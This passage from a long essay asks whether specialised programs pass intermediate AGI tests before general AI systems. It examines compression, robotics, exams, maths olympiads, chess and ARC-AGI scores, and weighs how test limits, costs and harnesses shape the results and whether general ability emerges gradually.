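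Without the contest's limits, a general system wins. Google DeepMind reported in 2023 that its language model Chinchilla could compress the same text to 8.3 percent of its original size, compared with 11.1 percent for the 2024 prize-winner. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Chinchilla may have seen much of the text in training. But the model takes up about 140 billion bytes, and including it makes the compressed file about 140 times as large as the original. Goertzel and Wigmore restricted their argument to limited resources, and in this case, which kind of system wins depends only on whether the limits apply.

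### Making coffee

In the coffee test, which comes from a remark by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's home. Adams and colleagues wrote detailed rules for it in 2012. The householder has no connection with the robot's developers. The robot starts at the front door and has to knock, explain itself, find the kitchen, work out how to use the equipment there, make coffee to the householder's taste, and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

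They thought the test would be "extremely difficult to cheat". A developer could store a description of every coffee machine on the market, but could not plan the arm movements for every combination of machine, cupboard and cup. They argued that it would be cheaper to build a robot that can learn household chores in general. This argument about costs conflicts with Goertzel and Wigmore's premise, even though Goertzel co-wrote both papers. In 2011 he and Wigmore had listed the coffee test as one that might be gamed.

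Robots have since done parts of it. In January 2024 the company Figure showed a humanoid robot making coffee after learning from about ten hours of video of people doing it. The robot put a pod in a machine it had trained on and pressed a button, which is roughly the kind of cheating the rules exclude. In April 2025 another company, Physical Intelligence, had a robot tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes not in its training data. That November the company showed a robot making espresso for a whole day on a professional machine, but the robot had practised that task.

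The espresso robot could do a difficult job in a familiar place, and the tidying robot could do easier jobs in unfamiliar places, but the test requires a difficult job in an unfamiliar place. These results are more than a year old, so robots may well have come closer to passing since. The results favour Adams and colleagues' prediction, because the robots that coped with strangers' homes ran a single general model trained on many kinds of robot and many tasks.

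### Degrees and jobs

A robot would have to pass dozens of courses to earn a university degree, so a program for just one subject would not get far. Japan's National Institute of Informatics tried something close to a big switch, a system that sends each task to a specialised program. From 2011, its Todai Robot project built separate programs for each subject in university entrance exams, aiming to get into the University of Tokyo. In 2016 the system scored 525 out of 950 on a mock national exam, well above the average applicant but not nearly enough for Tokyo. The team gave up on that aim the same year, mainly because its programs could not understand what they read.

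General models went further without any programs for particular subjects. Researchers at the Swiss university EPFL gave GPT-4 questions from 50 of its courses, and it answered about 66 percent correctly on average. At the University of Reading, Peter Scarfe and colleagues secretly submitted GPT-4's answers to online psychology exams. Markers failed to notice 94 percent of them and generally gave them higher grades than the students' work, except in the final-year module. These results cover only part of the test, since GPT-4 attended no classes and did no laboratory work, and the examiners had designed the exams to sort students who had done both. But even in 2023, GPT-4 would have been a better candidate than the collection of specialised programs.

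Nils Nilsson's employment test, the end goal of the Knoxville roadmap, also limits how developers may pass it. In a passage quoted by Adams and colleagues, Nilsson asks for systems that can learn any of thousands of jobs, rather than a special-purpose system for each job. This rule excludes a big switch, but to enforce it an examiner would have to know how a system acquired its skills.

AI systems' measured performance on paid work varies widely with the size of the task. In a September 2025 OpenAI study, experts compared AI models' work with that of professionals in 44 occupations and rated the best model's work at least as good in almost half of the tasks. A month later, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety reported that the best agent completed only 2.5 percent of 240 freelance projects to an acceptable standard. The OpenAI tasks were self-contained and had clear instructions, while the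 freelance work consisted of whole projects that had taken people about 29 hours on average. Models have improved a great deal since, so both figures are probably much too low for late 2026. The best-performing systems in both tests were general.

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng proposes a version of this test, called the Turing-AGI Test, that would take several days. A judge designs work for either a computer or a skilled professional, with internet access and ordinary software. The judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator, have it take calls, and give feedback along the way. The computer passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

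Ng leaves the choice of job to the judge because developers adjust their models to published tests, at least indirectly. This should also defeat most specialised programs, as long as judges choose unusual work. Call centres are a bad example here, because companies already sell systems built for them. A machine that passes has shown only that it can learn one job. The test would be far more convincing with 20 judges who chose 20 very different jobs, and the share of jobs passed would give a rough score for unfinished systems. Ng doesn't say how many judges there should be, and the test as described is pass or fail. Ng would be happy to see every current system fail it, since this would calm the hype about AGI.

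### Mathematical proofs

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, has six new problems a year, each worth seven points. Specialised and partly general systems have both attempted it under similar marking, so their results can be compared unusually directly.

In 2024 the specialised systems were well ahead of general models. Google DeepMind combined AlphaProof, which searches for proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, with AlphaGeometry 2, which does only geometry. Together the two systems scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas students get nine hours in all. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general model, solved about 13 percent of the problems on an easier American qualifying exam.

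A year later, general-purpose language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35, exactly enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary English, within the students' time limit. A specialised prover from the Chinese company ByteDance officially scored 30 on the same problems after three days, but another specialised system, from the start-up Harmonic, solved as many problems as the general models.

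Calling the model "general-purpose" needs a qualification, because Google DeepMind had given it a collection of good solutions and some hints about how to approach Olympiad problems. But students get the same kind of preparation, and the model could also write a letter or explain a tax form.

The Olympiad therefore only partly supports the premise. A specialised system reached silver first, and a funder looking at the results in 2024 would have seen the general models far behind. But the lead lasted only a year, and specialised systems did not reach gold first.

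### Programs for language

Something similar happened more slowly with ordinary language tasks. Until about 2018, researchers built a separate program for each task, such as deciding whether a film review was positive or finding the answer to a question in a paragraph. Then OpenAI trained its first GPT model to predict text and adapted copies to 12 tasks with a little extra training for each. The adapted copies beat the best specialised systems on nine of them. A few months later, Google's BERT set records on 11 tasks.

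Each adapted copy was still a kind of specialist, and for a while these copies outperformed a single model used for every task. In 2020 GPT-3, given only a few examples in its instructions, scored 72 on SuperGLUE, a collection of difficult language tasks. The best model with extra training on those tasks scored 89. GPT-4 mostly closed the gap in 2023. In OpenAI's comparison on seven benchmarks, it outscored the best earlier systems on six, even though some of those systems had special training for a particular benchmark. On the seventh, DROP, which requires arithmetic with facts from a passage, GPT-4 scored 81 and the best earlier system scored 88.

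For most of those years, specialised programs scored better on many individual tasks, as Goertzel and Wigmore would have expected. But general training was improving the specialised programs too, so a team that wanted to win at one task had good reason to start from a general model. Goertzel and Wigmore had feared the opposite, that competing for scores would draw teams away from general designs.

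### Chess

Specialised programs still reliably beat general ones at chess. Stockfish, a chess engine, is rated roughly 3,600, about 800 points above the best human players. OpenAI's o3 won a chess tournament that Kaggle held for general language models in August 2025. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, estimated its rating at about 1,200, the level of a casual club player.

General models have probably improved since, but the margin is very large. Even if one of them now played as well as Carlsen, Stockfish, which runs on a laptop, would still be expected to score about 99 percent of the points under the usual rating formula. Few tasks probably suit a specialised program as well as chess, because the rules have been fixed for centuries, the goal is clear, and a program can check millions of positions a second.

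A language model that can run other software could use Stockfish and play just as well. Whether this counts depends on what the test is for. It is fine for a company that wants good chess moves, but an examiner who wants to know how well the model plans should not let it use Stockfish.

### Where the premise holds and where it has failed

Specialised programs pass a test before partly general ones when their builders know the kind of task in advance and a few methods cover most of it, or when a tight limit on computation or program size rules out the general system. IQ questions, chess and the Hutter Prize all favour specialised programs for at least one of these reasons. Puzzles with a public format can too, as the early ARC contests showed. Specialised programs have not come first where the tasks vary too much for anyone to list the methods, even when the format is known. Years of work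 on specialised programs did not solve Winograd schemas, and no chatbot built for the Turing test passed it in its unrestricted form.

Cost explains much of this. Suppose that a specialised program costs $1 million per task, while a general system costs $1 billion to build and $10,000 to adapt to each task. For a single task, the specialised program is about a thousand times cheaper. The general system becomes cheaper overall after about 1,010 tasks, and each further task costs a hundredth of what a new specialised program would.

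Goertzel and Wigmore could reply that current language models are past Goertzel's critical level and so no longer count as half-built. This might explain GPT-4's results, but it is much less convincing for GPT-2, which beat the specialists at Winograd schemas but was bad at almost everything else.

A better defence is that a simpler program may exist for every task, even if nobody has found it yet. Developers can now often make one by training a small model on a large model's answers to a single kind of question. The small model may do that job as well as the large one, at a fraction of the cost. This supports the premise as a claim about which programs are possible, but not as an explanation of why intermediate tests fail. The specialised program comes second because its builders need the general system to make it. The general system can still get the top score on a test run before the specialised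 program exists.

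## How much does a test score depend on the computation allowed?

Goertzel and Wigmore restricted their claim to systems with limited resources, but did not specify which resources or how limited. The choice of limits can determine which system wins, as it does in the Hutter Prize for text compression.

"Limited computation" can mean that an examiner limits the training before a test, the processing during it, the money spent, the hardware, what a system may remember from one step to the next, or how many moves it may make. A system that uses little by one of these measures may use a lot by another.

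The three ARC tests are the best ones for studying how computation affects scores, because ARC Prize publishes both the scores and the running costs of many systems. ARC Prize counts solving problems with few resources as part of intelligence, so its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots score against cost.

### Scores and costs from 2020 to 2026

Scores in the table come from hidden tasks unless marked "public". Costs are per puzzle for the first two tests and per full run for the third, except where the table gives a different unit. "None" in the harness column means the system ran without special software around it.

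| Test | System | Score | Cost or hardware | Harness | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Best program search | about 20% | Contest computer | None | 2020 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 preview, smaller budget | 75% | $200 | None | Dec 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 preview, larger budget | 88% | Over $1,000 | None | Dec 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | CompressARC | 20% (public) | 20 minutes on one graphics card | None | 2025 |
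| ARC-AGI-1 | Pang's program-writing system | 77.1% | $2.56 | Pang's | 2025 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Tiny Recursive Model | 45% (public) | 7 million parameters | None | 2025 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Grok 4 Fast | 48.5% | $0.03 | None | 2025 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 | None | Nov 2025 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Vakde's small transformer | 44% (public) | $0.67 for the whole test | None | 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC, contest winner | 24% | $0.20 | Offline entry | Nov 2025 |
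| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 | None | Nov 2025 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | None | late 2025 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $31 | Poetiq's | Dec 2025 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.2 | 75% (public) | Under $8 | Poetiq's | Dec 2025 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | AlexNot | 13.3% (public) | $0.000035 | None | 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Fields Model, contest winner | 91.25% | Four L4 chips for 12 hours | Offline entry | Dec 2026 |
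| ARC-AGI-3 | Best model at launch | 0.5% | – | Standard | Mar 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | About $10,000 | Standard | June 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – | Standard | July 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.3% (public) | – | OpenAI's | July 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | $26,098 | Standard | Sept 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | $18,817 | OpenAI's | Sept 2026 |
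| ARC-AGI-3 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | – | Standard | late 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | – | Google's | late 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | – | Standard | Nov 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | – | OpenAI's | Nov 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – | Standard | Nov 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Tufa Labs, contest winner | 72.56% | One RTX PRO 6000 chip for nine hours | Offline entry | Dec 2026 |

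Small score differences between contest entries and commercial models mean little because the two groups are tested on different tasks. The organisers run final contest entries offline on a fully private set, but they test commercial models on a "semi-private" set because those tasks have to pass through the companies' servers.

### Buying a higher score

According to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), scores rose only gradually for several years after the program searches of the first ARC contest. They jumped in December 2024 with a preview of OpenAI's o3, a language model that reasons at length before answering. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports that the preview scored 75 percent at $200 a puzzle and 88 percent at more than $1,000 a puzzle.

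The larger run used about 172 times as much computation as the smaller one. If its cost rose in proportion, it came to roughly $34,000 a puzzle. OpenAI gained about 13 points from the extra computation, or around six points for every tenfold increase. A buyer would rarely pay that much for the higher score, but someone who saw only the two scores might think they came from different generations of model.

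Extra spending raised scores on ARC-AGI-2 more when it paid for a better procedure. The start-up Poetiq built a harness that repeatedly revises Gemini 3 Pro's answers. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the harness raised the model's score from 31 to 54 percent and its cost from $0.81 to $31 a puzzle. That is a gain of 23 points for a 38-fold increase in cost, or about 15 points per tenfold increase.

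Such a loop needs a way to tell better answers from worse ones. With ARC puzzles, a program can test a proposed rule by checking whether it reproduces the example grids. Many real problems have no such check, so extra computation would probably raise scores on them much less.

Systems also use computation they don't need. Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 tokens (fragments of text) of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000 tokens on the same puzzle. The computation a system used on a task is therefore only an upper limit on what the task required, and the actual requirement can be far lower.

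### The same score for less money

The model o3 scored 75 percent at $200 a puzzle. Eleven months later, Gemini 3 Pro reached the same score for 49 cents a puzzle, about 400 times less. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports that Pang's system, which has a language model write programs and builds a library of useful ones, had already scored 77.1 percent for an estimated $2.56 a puzzle.

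I don't think the whole fall in price per puzzle reflects progress in efficient reasoning. Gemini's training data probably contained ARC puzzles. Training on such puzzles makes the test cheaper to pass, and the price per puzzle doesn't include the cost of that training.

Price is also only a rough measure of computation, because companies can cut prices without changing the model. For some entries on its leaderboard, ARC Prize had to estimate costs from the price of a related model, such as OpenAI's o1-pro.

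### Training a model for 67 cents

Computation is counted differently for the small models in the table. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) that starts with no knowledge. Vakde trains it on the public training puzzles and on the examples from the test puzzles, with the test answers hidden. The whole process takes an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card.

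Vakde's 67 cents covered all 400 puzzles in the public test set, or about a sixth of a cent per puzzle. Grok 4 Fast, a cheap commercial model, scored 48.5 percent at 3.1 cents per puzzle. That price covers only running the model, which xAI had already trained at enormous expense, whereas Vakde's figure includes all the training.

CompressARC trains a separate network on each puzzle, using only that puzzle. Each network has 76,000 parameters (adjustable numbers), and the method solves 20 percent of the puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters, improves its answer in up to 16 steps, and solves 45 percent.

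These results are impressive, but the same systems scored poorly on the harder puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. Vakde's transformer scored 7 percent, the Tiny Recursive Model 8 percent and CompressARC 4 percent. None of them can do anything except ARC puzzles. They are much closer to the simple specialised systems in Goertzel and Wigmore's argument than to partly general ones.

Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents AlexNot, an even cheaper specialist with no neural network. The program searches for short rules with the help of built-in pattern detectors. It solved 13.3 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and each puzzle took 30 seconds of ordinary processor time and cost $0.000035. Because AlexNot left nearly all the contest's time unused, Case and Danger could run it together with NVARC, the 2025 contest winner, and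 the pair scored 31.5 percent on the contest leaderboard.

### How the budget decides the ranking

In late 2025, the best choice for ARC-AGI-2 depended on how much a buyer was willing to spend. This table uses results from Chollet and colleagues and the cost of Claude Opus 4.5 that ARC Prize published with the contest results.

| Maximum spending per puzzle | Best system within the limit | Score |
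|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | NVARC | 24% |
| $1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% |
| $5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| $40 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% |

NVARC's makers trained it on large numbers of artificial ARC puzzles, and it continued training during the test. This specialised system beat the general ones at 50 cents a puzzle, as Goertzel and Wigmore would have predicted, but a general model with no special software beat it at a dollar. An examiner who did not report the budget could have used the same two systems to argue that either kind of system was better.

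Dividing each score by its cost can rank a weaker system above a stronger one. By that measure, AlexNot scores about 3,000 times higher than NVARC, although it solves far fewer puzzles. Schaul and colleagues raised the same problem about random agents that act extremely fast.

The ranking can also change within weeks. Poetiq soon moved its harness to GPT-5.2 and scored 75 percent on the public puzzles for under $8 each, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). Public puzzles are a weaker test, so the real improvement over the earlier 54 percent is probably smaller, but the price per puzzle fell by about three quarters.

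### One year of progress on fixed hardware

The ARC contests hold the computing budget for the test itself roughly constant, which makes it easier to see how much the systems improved. Entrants in the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 contest had four L4 chips for 12 hours and no internet access (*ARCANA*, 2026). ARC Prize values this allowance at $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. An entry that must attempt all 240 hidden puzzles in one session has three minutes for each.

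ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a target of 85 percent within these limits. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed it. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25 percent on the private set, a score that EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports. The previous year's winner scored 24 percent. Both years used the same kind of hardware, so more computation during the test cannot explain the 67-point rise.

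Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, shows how an entrant could run a large general model under these limits. The starting point was an open language model with 176 billion parameters. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, it would need 352 gigabytes of memory, but the four chips have 96 gigabytes in total.

The model consists partly of "experts", sections of the network that it uses only for some inputs. Frieder removed some of the experts and stored the remaining ones at three bits per parameter. At that precision, even all 176 billion parameters would take up only 66 gigabytes. Frieder then trained the compressed model to imitate the original. During the test, several copies write and try out programs in separate workspaces, and another agent inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22 on the contest's running leaderboard.

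*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) measured some of the damage that compression does to a model. One heavily cut model wrote 248 programs, of which 91 would not run, mostly because of faulty indentation. A model that kept more of its experts had one such failure in 144. In a more careful comparison, where both versions continued from the same 165 pieces of reasoning, keeping eight experts that matter for code reduced the failures from 38 percent to 5.5 percent. A memory limit can badly damage one skill while leaving the rest of the model apparently intact. This is a small example of what Goertzel and Wigmore meant by "tricky", although here the developers found the missing parts and mostly fixed the problem.

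Small specialised systems improved too. *ARCANA*, with 48 million parameters, reached 32.5 percent under the contest's limits, and Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter model, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 percent on the leaderboard. Both would have beaten the 2025 winner. Frieder's compressed general model scored more than twice as much on the same hardware.

That reverses the result for 50 cents a puzzle in the earlier table. But "general" again needs qualifying, because Frieder had adapted the model to the contest, partly by rewarding it for good results during practice. The contest also counts only computation during the test, so entrants can use a 176-billion-parameter model without counting its original training.

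### Memory between moves

On ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar games, the largest differences in score came from what a system could remember. The best model at the launch in March 2026 scored 0.51 percent. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined two newer models, and both still scored under 1 percent. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a record of 1.5 percent, at a cost of about $10,000. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent.

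OpenAI found this low score puzzling, since Sol had beaten commercial video games. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders blame the standard harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after each move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again every time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

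OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps Sol's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long record when it no longer fits in the context window. With both on, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on those games.

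ARC Prize chose a plain harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface, so that differences in scores would come from the models rather than from software that one company has built. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to win these games with only the notes it chooses to keep. Since GPT-6 Astra's release, ARC Prize has published two results for models like it, one with the standard harness and one with a "provider adapter" that uses the company's own memory features. Astra's best scores were 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with the adapter.

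Both sides are partly right, but OpenAI has the better argument when the comparison is with people, because the human players remembered their reasoning from one move to the next. The two settings also contain no information about the games, and they reduced the computation used, so OpenAI was not simply using more computation to raise the score.

ARC Prize has the stronger argument for comparisons between companies. If each company picks its own software, a buyer cannot tell whether a lead comes from the model or the memory system around it. Examiners also cannot see the model's private reasoning, so they cannot check what information it kept from one move to the next.

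However, identical conditions do not affect all models equally. By Faisal's figures, the provider adapter added 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra and 48 for Gemini 4 Argon. Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2 percent, which may partly reflect how well it takes notes. Note-taking is useful, but an examiner measuring how well models learn new games might want it to count for less. With adapters, Astra and Argon both score close to 100 percent, so the test can barely distinguish them.

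### From general settings to software for one test

Retaining its earlier reasoning would help a model with almost any long task. Other harnesses are more closely tailored to ARC-AGI-3, and it is hard to say how much tailoring is legitimate. In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, the forum user lairv relayed the start-up Symbolica's claim that its harness was not specific to the ARC tests. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at the prompts.

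In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95 percent on the public games this way. It had scored 13 percent with the standard harness and 38 percent with OpenAI's settings.

Part of that 95 percent comes from a generous scoring rule. If the score on a game was below 80, Zeng and colleagues ran the game again with more reasoning and kept the better result. A second attempt would raise the average somewhat even if the extra reasoning did nothing. The games were also public, so developers could study them while building the harness. Even if both factors raised the score a lot, the harness still made a very big difference.

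NVIDIA (2026) reported a similar jump in August, when its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30 to 100 percent. According to Faisal, the team that won the 2026 contest's paper prize, led by Alexis Fox, gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done and let it search the record with code. Most of these successful methods give the model better access to its own past.

More elaborate software does not always help. According to ARC Prize's account of the leading offline entries in June 2026, Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools made its small open model perform worse. The third-placed entrant built a framework that generated several possible moves and chose among them, but the best run had this switched off. The same entrant found that results on the public games predicted the contest leaderboard poorly, which is another reason to be careful with the 95 percent figure.

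### More thinking, lower bills

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six effort levels, which control how much reasoning it does before it acts. Higher levels would presumably cost more.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
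| Very high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With OpenAI's harness, each increase in reasoning effort lowered the cost. With the standard harness, the highest effort gave the best score at the lowest cost. This is probably because a player who understands a game finishes it in fewer moves, and every extra move requires processing the record again. Low effort with the standard harness scored only half as much as no reasoning, and ARC Prize does not explain why.

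Limiting the computation per move can increase the total. Forbidding long reasoning to save money would have lowered the score and almost doubled the cost.

The table also shows that the effect of computation on scores can depend on the harness. Astra's score varied by 45 points across the six levels with the standard harness, but by about 3 with OpenAI's. Once the model could remember its reasoning, the amount of reasoning before each move hardly affected its score, at least on games that it could already solve.

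A cap on total spending would matter more. According to a note on ARC Prize's leaderboard, it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. All twelve of Astra's runs cost more than that, so none of its scores would have appeared if the rule had been applied strictly. ARC Prize also marks a task wrong if the model doesn't produce complete output for it, so a system that ran out of budget halfway would look less able than it is.

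### What human effort costs

ARC Prize has priced human effort in two ways. One counts participants' pay. Each received $115 for a 90-minute session and attempted about nine games, which comes to $12.78 per attempt, plus $5 for each game completed. The other counts only the cost of the electricity that would match the brain's energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour a session costs 0.6 cents and one attempted game costs 0.067 cents. Without the completion bonus, the first price is about 19,000 times the second.

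Astra's score of 99.9 percent cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if half of the 110 hidden games are in the semi-private set. People completed 42 percent of their attempts at the public games, and at that rate a completed game costs about $35 in pay and bonuses. By these estimates, Astra cost about ten times as much per game as hiring people, and about 500,000 times as much as the electricity to run a brain for one attempt.

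ARC Prize considers the brain's energy the closer equivalent of what an AI system uses. But comparing the cost of that energy with Astra's price is uneven, because the price also covers chips, buildings and any profit OpenAI makes. A fair comparison of energy would need Astra's electricity use, while one of money might include some of the cost of raising and educating the person, as well as the cost of training the model.

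The ranking reverses if the limit is on moves. At maximum effort with OpenAI's harness, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. So in September 2026, Astra learned these games from less experience than people did but used much more energy. That is a success by Chollet's standard but a rather poor result by a standard based on computation.

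### Costs that the leaderboards leave out

Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues argued in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* (2018) that benchmarks measure performance but omit most of the resources used to achieve it. These resources include data, expert knowledge, human oversight, software, computing, hardware and development time. Different people provide them at different stages, and the resources used to develop a general system can be spread over many uses.

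One proposal is to judge an advance by whether it offers a combination of performance and cost that nobody could get before. In late 2025 NVARC, Gemini 3 Pro and Poetiq's harness all qualified on ARC-AGI-2, because none was both cheaper and better than another. This method avoids deciding how many points a dollar is worth, but its result still depends on which costs people include.

The ARC-AGI-3 contest shows how much a test score can leave out about the computation used. Tufa Labs won with 72.56 percent, using a single chip for nine hours. If such a chip rents for $2 an hour, the run cost $18, while GPT-6 Astra's 62.7 percent on the standard harness cost $26,098. The two systems played different hidden games, but the cost difference is too large for that to matter much.

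The $18 excludes the months Tufa Labs spent fitting its system to this kind of game, the training of any open model it used, and the failed attempts. Teams submitted 98,208 entries to the two contests in 2026, and the winners are the best of these. At up to $50 of hardware time each, running them all could have cost as much as $4.9 million. Astra used no software made for the test, so the price of its run includes more of its total cost.

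The support for Goertzel and Wigmore's premise depends on which of these costs the limit covers. Under a limit on only the computation used during the test, a compressed general model beat the small specialised ones on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026. If the limit also covers training, the case for specialised models is far stronger, because Vakde's transformer solves 44 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles for 67 cents, and nobody can train a general language model for that amount.

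## Does general ability appear gradually or suddenly?

An intermediate test can work only if general ability starts to grow well before a system is complete. Goertzel expected ability to jump late because he thought the parts of a mind depend on one another. Other writers expect a late jump for different reasons, and since 2022 researchers have gathered considerable evidence on how language models' scores rise.

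### Arguments for a late jump

In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) distinguishes well-structured problems from ill-structured ones. A well-structured problem, such as chess, has a fixed set of moves and a clear goal. Building a general intelligence is ill-structured, because nobody can list the possible moves or say how much closer each one brings the goal. Roitblat thinks it also depends on insights, which arrive without a series of partial successes. One example is a puzzle that asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are cut off. The solver learns almost nothing from trying arrangements one by one, but sees at once that the task is impossible after noticing that every domino covers one dark square and one light one, while the missing corners had the same colour.

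On this view, AGI requires several such discoveries, and there may be no stage at which they partly work. Progress could look stalled for years, and the last step could then be small.

The analogy suits a single puzzle better than a long engineering project. One of Roitblat's examples of an insight is backpropagation, the method that made it practical to train neural networks with many layers. Networks trained with it got better at recognising images and speech over many years, but it did not produce AGI. If AGI needs ten more insights like that one, most of them should improve something measurable when they arrive, unless, as Goertzel and Wigmore hypothesise, they work only in combination.

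In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) claim that early AGI systems "will by definition do very poorly" on existing benchmarks, IQ tests and professional entrance exams. They use "early AGI" to mean a system that can keep learning on its own but may not know much yet. A bright four-year-old would likewise fail a law exam that a program full of stored law could pass. A team under pressure for results will be tempted to put its own knowledge into the system, which Voss and Jovanović call the "Narrow AI Trap".

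The argument is convenient for its proponents, who recommend a design of their own. Examiners could also get around the problem in the four-year-old example by teaching the child something and seeing how fast it learns. So the argument counts against tests of stored knowledge but much less against tests on unfamiliar tasks, where an early AGI of this kind ought to do fairly well.

Ruthenis, in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, holds that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. One analogy is Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation. A few simple features are enough to make a machine Turing-complete, and a machine that falls just short is far less capable. Ruthenis argues that people can model any system, from atoms to markets, by building new concepts out of old ones. Any agent in a world too big to fit in its mind needs the same ability,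 because it cannot know in advance which concepts it will need.

But Turing-completeness describes what a system can compute with unlimited time and memory. With enough memory, a 1980s home computer can run any program that a data centre can, but it would take longer than a human lifetime to train even a small modern language model. Ruthenis accepts that general systems will differ in computing power, and in how often and how well they use their general reasoning. A new AGI might therefore behave almost exactly like the systems before it, and the jump inside the system might come before any visible one. Similarly, humans hunted and gathered for thousands of years after their brains reached modern size.

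Given these concessions, test scores could rise smoothly past the critical moment. Ruthenis similarly concludes that a weak AGI would be very hard to recognise from outside. Gradual progress therefore doesn't count against the view, but a sudden rise on a benchmark does little to support it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* is mainly about whether people will agree that AGI is close, though it is sometimes cited as an argument for a sudden jump. In an experiment he describes, people alone in a room filling with smoke usually reported it, while people sitting with others who ignored the smoke usually did not. A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to react. Yudkowsky expected no event before AGI to do the same, partly because even insiders misjudge how close they are. In 1901, two years before he and his brother flew, Wilbur Wright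 thought powered flight was 50 years away. When Yudkowsky asked a panel of leading researchers what AI surely could not do within two years, one named a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, but a language model reached 90 percent in 2019.

This argument applies even if progress is gradual, because slow change doesn't give people a clear signal to act either. But the argument has held up only partly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) says that METR's chart of the length of tasks that AI can complete helped to inspire calls for a slowdown before the subject reached the front pages in summer 2026. So a graph of partial progress moved people to act, although they still disagree about what it shows.

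### The dispute over emergent abilities

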